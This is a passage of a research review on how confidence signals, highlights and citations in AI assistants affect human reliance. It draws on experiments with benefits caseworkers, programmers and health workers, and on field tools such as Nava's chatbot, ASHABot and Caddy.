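Villavicencio and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement, that models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident and that the questions were hard. Overconfidence is a poor explanation for the single score. Screenshots in the paper show uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, an AUROC of 0.92. Seven answers are far too few to judge the model, but the scores these participants saw were a useful signal. Someone who did no research and rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have got at least five of the eight questions right, compared with the group's average of 4.9.

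Participants did respond to the score. They reported searching the web on 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, so they directed their effort roughly where it was needed. But searching did not always lead to the right answer. One participant described having to "really dig" to check answers with an uncertainty of about 50%. Another reported searching carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right. The display could flag a doubtful answer, but finding the right one took medical reading that many participants could not do well in a few minutes. The label may also have confused participants. Warren and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant, and a large number beside the word "uncertainty" is easy to misread as a good sign.

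The study can't show how much the level of detail mattered, because each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty. The single score was the model's stated uncertainty. The map used the model's stated uncertainty for each argument, which the researchers then adjusted. The colours came from token probabilities, which partly reflect choices of wording. The displays also differed in layout and in what participants could click. The researchers reviewed every question to make sure the three displays gave a similar overall impression, and they argue that each level of detail needs its own method. But they also note in their survey of methods that software can combine token probabilities into a score for a reasoning step or a whole answer. An experiment that did this could vary the level of detail while keeping the estimation method the same.

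Both medical studies also used many people but few questions. The results on overreliance rest on four wrong answers in each study, and different errors might have been easier or harder to catch. There was less overreliance to remove in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, where people without a signal agreed with the AI 67% of the time, compared with 81% in the earlier study. The lower rate may be due to growing awareness of AI errors, which many participants mentioned having seen. The search panel on the screen or the different answers may also explain it.

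### Interventions that cut all reliance

A similar problem appeared in Bo and colleagues' experiment with logic questions and a jar of beans. Besides the reminder to verify and the highlights on improbable words, they tested advice that gave hints without the answer. In the bean task, this advice left out the final step of the calculation.

The table covers people whose first answer differed from the advice. For the beans, it counts any movement towards the advice as accepting it.

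| | Logic: accepted good advice | Logic: rejected bad advice | Beans: accepted good advice | Beans: rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62%* | 93% | 23% |
| Hints without the answer | 58% | 63%* | 67%* | 43%* |

The bean task shows the trade-off most clearly. With hints, people rejected bad advice almost three times as often, but they also ignored a third of the good advice instead of a tenth. Their *d′* was about 0.3 with plain advice and 0.26 with hints, so they were more reluctant to follow advice but no better at judging it. When only people who moved almost all the way to the advised number were counted as using the advice, highlighting significantly reduced the use of good advice, from 47% to 30%.

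None of the interventions significantly changed people's final accuracy. On the logic questions, participants got 36% right alone and 46% with advice. If they had always sided with whoever was right, they would have reached 62%. They also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the mistakes. Highlighting had another drawback, since it was the only intervention that made the advice seem less accurate.

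The reminder did best on the logic questions, perhaps because it took almost no effort to read and participants could reread the passage. With the beans, they had only a photograph to check against. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder over time. A caseworker who sees the same sentence under 40 answers a day would probably stop reading it within a week.

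### Two cases where marks helped

Coloured marks have worked in other settings. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose delivery vehicles by comparing pairs of sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and picking the one with more cargo space for its length.

Their first experiment showed why a signal might be needed. People took 3.4 minutes per comparison with ordinary web search and 1.6 minutes with a language model. The two groups were about equally accurate on easy comparisons. On one hard comparison, where the model tended to give a vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, accuracy was 93% with web search and 47% with the model. People nevertheless rated the two tools as equally reliable, so those who were misled apparently did not notice.

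In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model for three vehicle comparisons, two easy and one hard. One group saw measurements coloured red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw measurements above 50% coloured green, and a third saw no colours. On the hard comparison, 26% of people without colours chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. On the easy comparisons, accuracy was high in all three groups.

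The extra right answers came mostly from follow-up questions. Among people who put the whole hard comparison into one query, 15 of the 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with two of the 19 without. Only five of 24 with colours had done so on the easy comparison just before it, so the colours mostly prompted checks when there was something to find.

This is the best result for a confidence signal in any of these experiments, but the set-up was very favourable. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for everything except the first query on the hard comparison, so the mistake tended to appear in red and anyone who asked again got the right figures. A real chatbot that has learned an outdated benefit rule may assign it a high probability and repeat it when asked again. The experiment had only one hard comparison. It shows that people will act on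 an accurate mark when checking takes seconds, but not how often a real tool would produce one.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of choosing what to highlight in AI-written code. Thirty employees of a large technology company, all with some experience of the programming language Python, corrected three faulty pieces of code. Each person worked once without highlights, once with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and once with highlights on code that at least four of six other programmers had edited when correcting the same piece. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

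| | No highlights | Improbable words | Code that others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task (limit 10 minutes) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of highlighted code changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished about a minute sooner with highlights based on edits than with highlights based on probability. They also finished sooner than with no highlights, but that difference was smaller and only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed look large but were not significant with 30 people.

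One task shows why the source of the marks mattered. The code was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The edit-based display marked only that zero, and deleting it made the code pass every test. The probability-based display instead marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model could have started a line differently.

The edit-based marks were close to an answer key because other people had already corrected the same code using tests. A benefits tool can't have such corrections for a new question. It could learn from logs of what caseworkers usually change, such as dates or income limits, and Vasconcelos and colleagues propose building a more general model from such records. But the logs would miss errors that caseworkers overlook.

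Even good highlights carry a risk, because users may overlook errors that aren't highlighted. With edit-based highlights, programmers changed 13% of the unhighlighted code, compared with 21% of the code when nothing was highlighted. This is efficient if the highlights catch everything. In the base 7 task, however, the code without the extra zero still failed in one rare case that neither the tests nor the highlights caught.

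### From a mark to a corrected answer

A mark prevents an error only if it falls on the error, the person checks it, and the check leads to a correction. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

$$\text{share of errors corrected} = m \times k \times s$$

Here *m* is the share of errors that are marked, *k* is the share of marked errors that people check, and *s* is the share of those checks that produce the right answer. If a tool marks 80% of its errors, and a caseworker checks half of the marked errors and finds the right answer in 90% of those checks, she corrects 36% of all the errors. On a harder subject, where only 30% of her checks succeed, she corrects 12% with equally good marks. The formula leaves out errors that people find without help and right answers that they wrongly change.

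| Experiment | What the signal followed | How people could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | One known error | Ask again and get true figures | Accuracy on the hard comparison rose from 26% to 53–58% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, edit-based | Code that other programmers had changed | Run the code and its tests | Faster work than with probability-based marks |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, probability-based | Improbable words, many of them correct | Run the code and its tests | No benefit |
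| Villavicencio and colleagues, one score | Mostly the wrong answers | Search on hard medical questions | No gain in accuracy |
| Bo and colleagues, highlighting on logic questions | Improbable words | Think again | Bad advice rejected more often, with no significant gain in appropriate reliance |
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | Nothing, because placement was random | Links and web search | Accuracy rose from 64% to 73% |

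In the vehicle experiment, *m* and *s* were both close to 1 by design. About half of the people whose first query was complete asked a meaningful follow-up question, which fits an accuracy of just over half. With the single medical score, *m* was fairly high, but *s* was the weak point. With probability-based marks on code, *m* was low, even though these programmers could easily test a suspicion.

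The random hedges helped even though they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. But half of the AI's answers were wrong, so almost any extra checking was likely to find an error. In a tool that is wrong one time in 20, random hedges would send a caseworker to check, on average, 19 right answers for every wrong one.

Making checks easier may help as much as improving the score. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a pilot in which people could open an answer's source with one click. Adding "I'm not sure" raised the share of sources they opened from 30% to 70%. Only six people took part, so this is only tentative evidence that hedges and convenient sources might work well together.

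For the caseworker with the 58-year-old client, the most useful mark would be on the age "54", with a link to the current memo beside it. She could read "64" in the memo and correct the reply herself without needing to understand the model's reasoning. A red patch on "exempt" would be less helpful because it wouldn't show her which fact to look up. If the doubt concerned how her local office handles late paperwork, there might be no page to link to, and it would be more useful to give her the phone number of someone who knows.

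This is a reason to mark a few facts that the worker can look up, such as ages, dates and amounts, instead of colouring every improbable word. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements, and found in pilot tests that schemes with more than two colours worked less well. The programmers studied by Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted marks narrow enough to locate an error, but strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought could be distracting.

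In the five main experiments, the researchers recruited only these programmers for skills relevant to the task. The programmers could read the code, run it and see whether a change had worked, which a non-expert worker often can't do with an AI's answer. In the other experiments, the researchers paid online participants to answer questions that affected nobody's benefits or health. A caseworker has more reason to check an AI's answer than those participants did, but has less time and a queue of clients.

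## Benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles: an experiment with right and wrong suggestions

Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers through nonprofits that help clients in Los Angeles apply for food benefits. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one.

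The suggestions had no confidence signal and no citations, so nothing on the screen distinguished the right ones from the wrong ones. The experiment therefore measures the problem a confidence signal would have to solve, but can't show whether a signal would solve it.

### Setting the chatbot's accuracy

The researchers based the questions on SNAP quality-control data, which record the mistakes that state agencies make in real cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, auditors from two states revised them, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid for clients who are over 60 or disabled but not for other adults. Each question had four or five options, so guessing would give a score of 20% to 25%.

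The chatbot showed answers that the researchers had collected in advance from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For each question, they picked the most helpful right answer and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. They set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions) to 100%, by choosing which of the two answers each caseworker saw. The results therefore don't go out of date each time models improve.

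| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% accurate | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% accurate | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% accurate | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The third column is derived from the number of caseworkers at each level. The best chatbots raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, a large gain for people who already did this work. The median time per question was about the same with and without suggestions, at 37 or 38 seconds.

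### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, but they would have scored about 98% if they had followed every suggestion. Their accuracy kept up with the chatbot's until the chatbot was about 80% accurate, then fell behind. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Underreliance was worst on hard questions, where suggestions that were always right raised accuracy from 22% to 65%. Caseworkers still got about a third of these questions wrong with the right answer on their screens.

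The plateau doesn't require caseworkers to have become warier as chatbots improved. Across all questions, they answered correctly 79% of the time when the suggestion was right and 18.5% of the time when it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with every chatbot, a chatbot with accuracy *a* would have produced an accuracy of about

$$0.79a + 0.185(1-a)$$

For the three groups in the table, this gives 57%, 71% and 77%, close to the actual 57%, 73% and 76%. On this reading, caseworkers' accuracy rises steadily towards a ceiling of about 79%, because they turn down some right suggestions however good the chatbot is. In the study's own statistical models, a straight line fits the scores slightly better than the three bands do, which is consistent with this reading. Only 17 caseworkers saw chatbots between 80% and 93% accurate, too few to locate a bend in the line.

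Other results also suggest that caseworkers treated good and bad chatbots alike. They agreed with the suggestions about equally often whatever the chatbot's accuracy. The more a caseworker had agreed with the chatbot so far, the more likely she was to agree with the next suggestion. At the end, caseworkers estimated on average that 76% of the suggestions had been right. Those whose chatbot had been wrong 21 times gave much the same estimates as those whose chatbot had never been wrong. The correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

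Caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate scored higher. Even the worst chatbot, at 53%, was slightly more accurate than caseworkers working alone, so following it more often tended to help, whether or not their trust in it was justified.

Gosciak and colleagues believe the plateau comes from a lack of trust. Inattention is another possible cause, because 37% of participants failed a hidden check, midway through the test, that asked them to select a particular wrong answer. But caseworkers who passed the check also scored only 77% with the best chatbots, so inattention can't explain much of the gap.

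### When a wrong suggestion does most harm

To compare right and wrong suggestions fairly, the researchers used only the 35 questions (out of 89) for which they had shown at least some caseworkers a wrong suggestion. They rated questions as easy, medium or hard based on how well the control group did. On easy questions, caseworkers were right 75% of the time on their own but only 30% after a wrong suggestion. Many of them probably knew the right answer but followed the chatbot's suggestion instead.

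Caseworkers also did worse after wrong suggestions on the four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances, such as the one about medical travel. They answered 33% of these correctly on their own and 7% after a wrong suggestion. The invented case of the 58-year-old client is similar, because the work rule depends on her age.

Even so, Gosciak and colleagues consider unused right suggestions the larger problem as chatbots improve, and a rough calculation supports them. If a chatbot answered 100 questions and got 85 right, caseworkers would still answer about 18 of those 85 wrongly at the rates in the study. The 15 wrong suggestions would turn about three answers from right to wrong, because caseworkers would have missed most of those questions anyway. Hiding every wrong suggestion would prevent about three wrong answers, while persuading caseworkers to accept every right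 one would prevent about 18. A confidence signal for this work would have to warn caseworkers about doubtful suggestions and also be reliable enough for them to believe it when it shows high confidence.

### How often a suggestion must be right

The paper doesn't calculate how accurate a suggestion must be before showing it helps, but its figures are enough to work this out. Let *N* be caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion, *R* their accuracy with a right suggestion and *W* their accuracy with a wrong one. If a suggestion has a chance *q* of being right, caseworkers who see it will be right with probability

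$$qR + (1-q)W$$

Showing the suggestion helps if this is greater than *N*, which means that

$$q > \frac{N-W}{R-W}$$

On easy questions, the break-even point is (75.0 − 29.7)/(85.4 − 29.7) = 45.3/55.7, or 81%. On hard ones it is (22.4 − 13.2)/(67.7 − 13.2) = 9.2/54.5, or 17%.

| Questions | No suggestion (*N*) | Right suggestion (*R*) | Wrong suggestion (*W*) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
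| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On an easy question, a right suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by ten percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 45, so right suggestions have to be more than four times as common as wrong ones to improve accuracy overall. On a hard question, a right suggestion adds 45 points and a wrong one takes away nine. Caseworkers on their own did no better than guessing on hard questions, so wrong suggestions couldn't lower their accuracy much.

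A tool with a calibrated confidence score could use these thresholds to decide when to show a suggestion. Suppose the score is 70%, meaning seven in ten such suggestions are right. On an easy question, showing the suggestion would lower caseworkers' expected accuracy from 75% to 69%, so the tool should hold it back. On a medium question, showing it would raise expected accuracy from 54% to 62%, and on a hard one from 22% to 51%.

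A single cut-off for all questions would work badly. If a developer hid every suggestion scored below 80%, users would lose suggestions with a 60% chance of being right, which would have raised accuracy on a hard question from 22% to 46%. The score must also be calibrated, because the rule compares it with a fixed number. With a very overconfident model, the tool would hide almost nothing.

The thresholds are rough, especially the one for easy questions, which depends on only four questions. That threshold was 86% among caseworkers who passed the attention check. The real difference between easy and hard questions may also be smaller than the table shows. The researchers sorted questions by the control group's answers, and some questions had as few as eight, so some probably landed in the easy group because a few people guessed well.

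A more serious limitation is that the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. In an office, caseworkers with a hard question can often check the manual or ask a colleague instead of using a chatbot's suggestion. If looking up the rule raised accuracy without the chatbot on hard questions to 60%, and caseworkers who saw a suggestion didn't look it up, the break-even point would rise from 17% to 86%. The low break-even point for hard questions therefore applies mainly when caseworkers would otherwise guess.

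The thresholds are for suggestions shown without a score. If caseworkers saw "70%" beside the text, they might resist wrong suggestions more often and use fewer right ones, which would change *R* and *W*. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. And on a multiple-choice test, a caseworker can't tell the client that she will find out and call back.

The multiple-choice format probably also overstates the chatbot's accuracy. The study tested a real chatbot built for these caseworkers by Nava, a company that develops technology for public services. The chatbot got 85% of 89 multiple-choice questions right but only 76% when the researchers removed the options. Many of its open-ended answers failed because they focused on minor points without answering the question. The caseworkers said only about half of the test questions resembled their daily work.

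To use the thresholds, a tool would also have to identify which questions are easy. The auditors sorted the questions by difficulty before the experiment, but about half of their labels did not match the control group's results. Difficulty also varies from person to person. For example, a caseworker who mostly serves older clients may know the rule on medical travel by heart. The caseworker's own confidence may indicate difficulty better than an expert's label, but using it creates a new problem.

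### Why a calibrated score may not be enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a caseworker can make poor decisions if she simply trusts a calibrated score more when it is higher. The score can be perfectly calibrated over all cases but mislead her once she combines it with what she already believes.

Suppose a tool shows a caseworker the chance that a client is exempt from a work rule, but only after she has formed her own view. These figures for 200 clients are invented.

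| | Caseworker fairly sure the client is exempt | Caseworker unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool shows 60%** | 45 of 50 exempt (90%) | 15 of 50 exempt (30%) |
| **Tool shows 80%** | 8 of 20 exempt (40%) | 72 of 80 exempt (90%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 clients with a score of 60% are exempt, and 80 of the 100 with a score of 80% are. The caseworker's confidence is informative too, since 76% of clients are exempt when she is fairly sure and 67% when she is unsure. But when the score is 80% and she is fairly sure, the client is usually not exempt. This could happen if the tool and the caseworker had both learned the same outdated age limit.

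A sensible caseworker who is fairly sure that a client is exempt will tell him so when the tool shows 60%, and she will usually be right. If she is just as sure and the tool shows 80%, she has even more reason to tell him, but she will be wrong 60% of the time. To make the best decisions, she would have to become less willing to say "exempt" as the score rose. She is unlikely to discover such a strange rule, and few people would follow it.

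Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further requirement, which they call human-alignment. For a yes-or-no question, let *h* be the person's own confidence that the answer is yes and *b* the tool's. The tool is aligned with the person if

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{yes} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

The probability that the answer is yes must never fall when either the person or the tool becomes more confident in a yes. The example breaks this rule. With an aligned tool, a person can always reach the best decisions by giving higher scores more weight.

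One remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, when the caseworker is fairly sure, the tool would show 90% where it used to show 60%, and 40% where it used to show 80%. The tool would then have to ask for her view before showing its score, which adds a step to every question. Its developer would also need enough past answers to calibrate each level, each with a record of how confident a caseworker had been.

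Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in an existing set of 15,063 judgements by 471 people, who had help from an AI on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. People with AI help beat the AI alone only on the city task, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. This evidence is weak because the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

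Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a card game with 703 online participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, then saw the AI's estimate and could change their guess. In the first three groups, the AI's estimates were calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw.

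Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. A buyer who compared only expected calibration error (ECE) would have chosen the poorly aligned group's AI, which helped least, because it had the lowest measured ECE of the three, 0.036 compared with 0.055 and 0.090.

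Changing the visible cards also changed what players knew, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of alignment. A fourth group gives a better test. Its players saw the same kinds of cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had used data from 302 other participants to recalibrate the AI's estimates for each level of player confidence. Recalibration improved decisions by only about two percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not. Better alignment probably helps, but the gain from this method was small for the amount of data it needed.

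Alignment may also make a tool easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, point out that without alignment, a person may need to learn a separate rule for every combination of her confidence and the tool's. If she has four levels of confidence and the tool has ten, that makes 40 rules. With perfect alignment, she needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of her confidence.

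The researchers measure how well a program learns by its regret, the total value it loses over *T* decisions compared with making the best decision each time. With |*H*| levels of human confidence and |*B*| levels of AI confidence, regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as √(|*H*|·|*B*|·*T*) without alignment. With perfect alignment, a program can keep regret from growing faster than √(|*H*|·*T* log *T*), however many levels the AI has. The researchers tested this in simulations with no new participants, using data from the card game and the four older tasks. Programs that assumed alignment did better than one that did not, except on the income task.

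People can learn this way only if they find out the right answer after each decision. Card players learn it immediately, but caseworkers may have to wait months. The theory also covers only yes-or-no decisions, and many benefit questions have more than two possible answers.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment on decisions with AI help, found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. When this made people more sure of themselves than their accuracy justified, they adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions and made more errors. A tool that relied on the caseworker's confidence would therefore have to record it before showing a score, and its developer would have to check periodically whether her "fairly sure" still meant the same thing.

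### Nava's chatbot in real offices

Nava also piloted its chatbot in real casework for 14 weeks, giving it to 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot was inside Benefit Navigator, a web tool they used to help clients find benefits and tax credits. Chen, Esposito and colleagues summarise the results in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. The group includes Nava staff and several of the researchers behind the experiment.

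Unlike the suggestions in the experiment, the chatbot's answers came with evidence. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* explains that the model answers only from a hand-picked set of official documents, the same ones caseworkers train on. After writing a plain-language answer, the model lists the paragraphs it used, and ordinary software copies them word for word and links to the originals. Because the model doesn't write the quotations, it can't invent them, but it can still misread a real paragraph or pick one that doesn't answer the question.

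The chatbot has instructions to say that it doesn't know if the documents don't contain the answer. This confidence signal has only two levels, and it indicates whether the documents cover the question, not how likely the answer is to be right. Chen and colleagues overstate the effect when they write in their summary that these guardrails prevent hallucinations. The guardrails may well make hallucinations rarer, but the same chatbot got about a quarter of the open-ended test questions wrong.

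About 65% of the caseworkers who had access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use fell during the pilot and varied by site. A few "super users" appeared at organisations that took an active part in training and kept encouraging staff. Sites with quick client turnover used the chatbot more than those that worked with the same clients over a long period.

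Opinions of the chatbot were mixed. 40% of people would warmly recommend it, and its net promoter score, which is that share minus the share who would not recommend it, was 11. This implies that about 29% would not recommend it. Chen and colleagues found promising evidence that the chatbot reduced the burden of learning the rules, but considered it inconclusive, partly because few people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short description of the evaluation, omits this caveat and says that the tool reduced this burden.

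Both summaries also say that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. This estimate comes from the experiment, in which the researchers chose the suggestions, not from caseworkers' answers to real clients. It must be a relative increase, because average accuracy across all the chatbot groups rose 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives reasons for the chatbot's limited use. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others preferred official websites or felt they already knew the answer. If they did know it, skipping the chatbot was sensible, since wrong suggestions do the most harm on easy questions. The chatbot also lacked local information that caseworkers often needed, such as nearby shelters and hotlines.

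Some caseworkers feared passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. Such a date could have revealed that the age limit in the SNAP example was outdated, regardless of the model's confidence. Caseworkers could also interpret it without knowing anything about calibration.

Caseworkers who liked the chatbot valued its speed and its sources. One told Nava that it was good to see where the information came from, and another trusted it more than Google, which might return a page from 2020. Nava PBC's product page, *Assistive Chatbot*, quotes a third as saying, "I don't have to go outside of the chatbot to go and search". But a caseworker could also treat a quotation from a source as proof without reading it.

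The pilot summary gives no figures for how often caseworkers opened the sources, how often the chatbot said "I don't know" or how often it misled someone. Gosciak and colleagues note earlier findings that citations can raise trust, and are now studying whether citations also make caseworkers more accurate. Higher trust alone would have helped in their experiment, where even the worst chatbot was slightly better than none. But it would do harm on easy questions if the citations made wrong answers more convincing. A useful follow-up would show real quotations beside both right and wrong suggestions, and let caseworkers open the manual.

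## Three field tools that flag doubt or pass it to a person: ASHABot, Caddy and AI Consult

When Nava's chatbot replies "I don't know", the caseworker has to find the answer elsewhere. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives. Caddy drafts answers for Citizens Advice advisers in Britain, and a supervisor checks every draft. AI Consult, used in clinics in Kenya, lets the clinician decide first and displays a warning if it detects a problem. Workers have used ASHABot, Caddy and AI Consult with real clients or patients.

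### ASHABot: referring unanswered questions

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), village health workers who visit pregnant women and newborns and advise on vaccination and contraception. They start with three to four weeks of training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months of training but are often hard to reach because each covers several villages.

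Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, describe a chatbot on WhatsApp that Microsoft Research built with the Indian nonprofit Khushi Baby. It handles a question in five steps:

1. The health worker types or speaks a question in Hindi, or taps one that the bot suggests. The software transcribes any speech and translates the question into English.
2. The bot searches a set of documents chosen by doctors, such as government guidelines and ASHA handbooks. GPT-4 then writes an answer from the passages it finds.
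3. If the passages don't contain an answer, the bot replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several nurse-midwives.
4. The model looks for the most common answer among their replies. It needs at least three relevant replies, and it asks more nurse-midwives if there is a tie.
5. The bot sends this consensus answer to the health worker. Doctors must approve the information before the bot can use it for later questions.

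In a pilot from March to May 2024, Khushi Baby's field staff asked 374 questions and judged ASHABot's replies. They marked 273 as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and 9 as wrong. The bot replied "I don't know" to the other 75, so by the staff's count it was wrong on 3% of the 299 questions it answered. Two doctors who reviewed separate batches of answers gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%, so the field staff may have missed some errors.

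Three of the nine wrong answers came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, for example about doses. The bot had found answers in its documents, so nothing triggered a referral to a person.

Most of the "I don't know" replies resulted from language errors. In one case, the software translated "ASHA" as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi. The developers therefore began showing a transcript of the spoken question beside each "I don't know". A health worker who sees that the bot transcribed "Antara", a contraceptive injection, as "Anna" can ask again. She could not have identified the error from a bare refusal or a low percentage.

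### Whether ASHABot had earned its users' trust

In the field study, 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan had access to the bot for 107 days. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, and the bot classed 1,612 of them as clinical questions. It answered 1,348 of these itself and replied "I don't know" to the other 264. One ASHA sent 555 messages, while two sent none.

Ramjee and colleagues interviewed 18 of the ASHAs after two months. The ASHAs generally trusted the bot, partly because it flagged questions it couldn't answer. They had also tested it on questions they could already answer and compared its replies with handbooks, doctors or their supervisors. They checked it less often as it kept passing these tests.

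These tests were sensible, but an ASHA can only run them on familiar subjects, where the bot is probably most reliable. The "I don't know" replies are weaker evidence, because they show that the bot can decline when it finds no answer in its documents, but not that it will decline when a document is wrong or it has misread one.

At the pilot's error rate, about 40 of the bot's 1,348 answers would have been wrong. Yet the ASHAs reported only two answers that conflicted with what they knew. Both reports came from the most active user, and the researchers judged the bot right both times. The actual number of errors may have been lower, since ASHAs sent 59% of their messages by tapping suggested questions, which the bot was probably well prepared to answer. But even if there were only ten errors, users missed all of them. Trust in the bot was therefore reasonable on average, but there is no evidence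 that ASHAs could tell when it was wrong.

Two incidents show what this could mean for patients. One ASHA had accidentally swapped two babies' vaccines. The bot told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she relaxed. She said she would otherwise have visited the homes repeatedly to make sure the babies were well, so if the answer had been wrong, probably nobody would have noticed. Another ASHA asked about accidentally giving infants too much iron syrup. The bot replied that it didn't know, so she asked a more senior health officer, who reassured her.

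Referring a question to a person can also introduce errors. In one of the two conflicts, the bot said to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, while the ASHA believed they should be taken at night after food. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her, but according to Ramjee and colleagues both were wrong. If three nurse-midwives are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time, but voting won't help if they all learned the same mistaken rule.

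### The nurse-midwives' workload

The referral system rarely produced an answer. Nurse-midwives sent an average of 2.3 replies per question, but the bot needed at least three relevant ones. It reached a consensus on only 19 of the 264 questions. Those answers took an average of 59 hours, by which time the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere.

The bot sent each nurse-midwife about 461 prompts over the study, or more than four a day, and the nurse-midwives agreed to look at the question about 22% of the time. They were not paid for this work, and some found the questions too basic. Some questions also lacked important details, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and the system gave the nurse-midwives no way to ask.

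Most of the nurse-midwives ignored questions they couldn't answer instead of replying "I don't know". One explained, "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer". Admitting ignorance thus put their reputations at risk, although it made the bot seem more trustworthy. The bot also thanked them for every reply, right or wrong, so they learned little from answering.

Adding documents can reduce referrals. Before the pilot, the bot failed to answer 76 of 197 common questions, and the developers added material on those topics. But each addition may contain errors or go out of date.

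ASHABot has since expanded to 869 ASHAs, who have sent more than 24,000 messages, according to Microsoft's undated article *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*. If the bot still refers 15% of messages, as in the field study, nurse-midwives would need to send nearly 11,000 replies to about 3,600 questions. Microsoft says that their combined answers come back within hours, which would be much faster than in the field study. The long-term goal is to offer the bot to all one million ASHAs, so it will need either far fewer referrals or people paid to answer them.

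### Caddy: a supervisor checks every draft

Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales that help people with problems such as debt, housing and benefits. Its advisers are trained but can't know every rule in all these areas. Caddy lets them ask questions in the chat software they already use. It searches public guidance and internal training material and drafts an answer. A supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser can use it.

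*Caddy*, a summary by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports initial results from a randomised controlled trial that compared advisers with and without access to the tool. Advisers with access were twice as likely to say they felt confident about their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's problem. Supervisors passed 80% of the tool's drafts to advisers unchanged, and an answer took about four minutes, including the review. Six local offices were using Caddy at the time of the summary.

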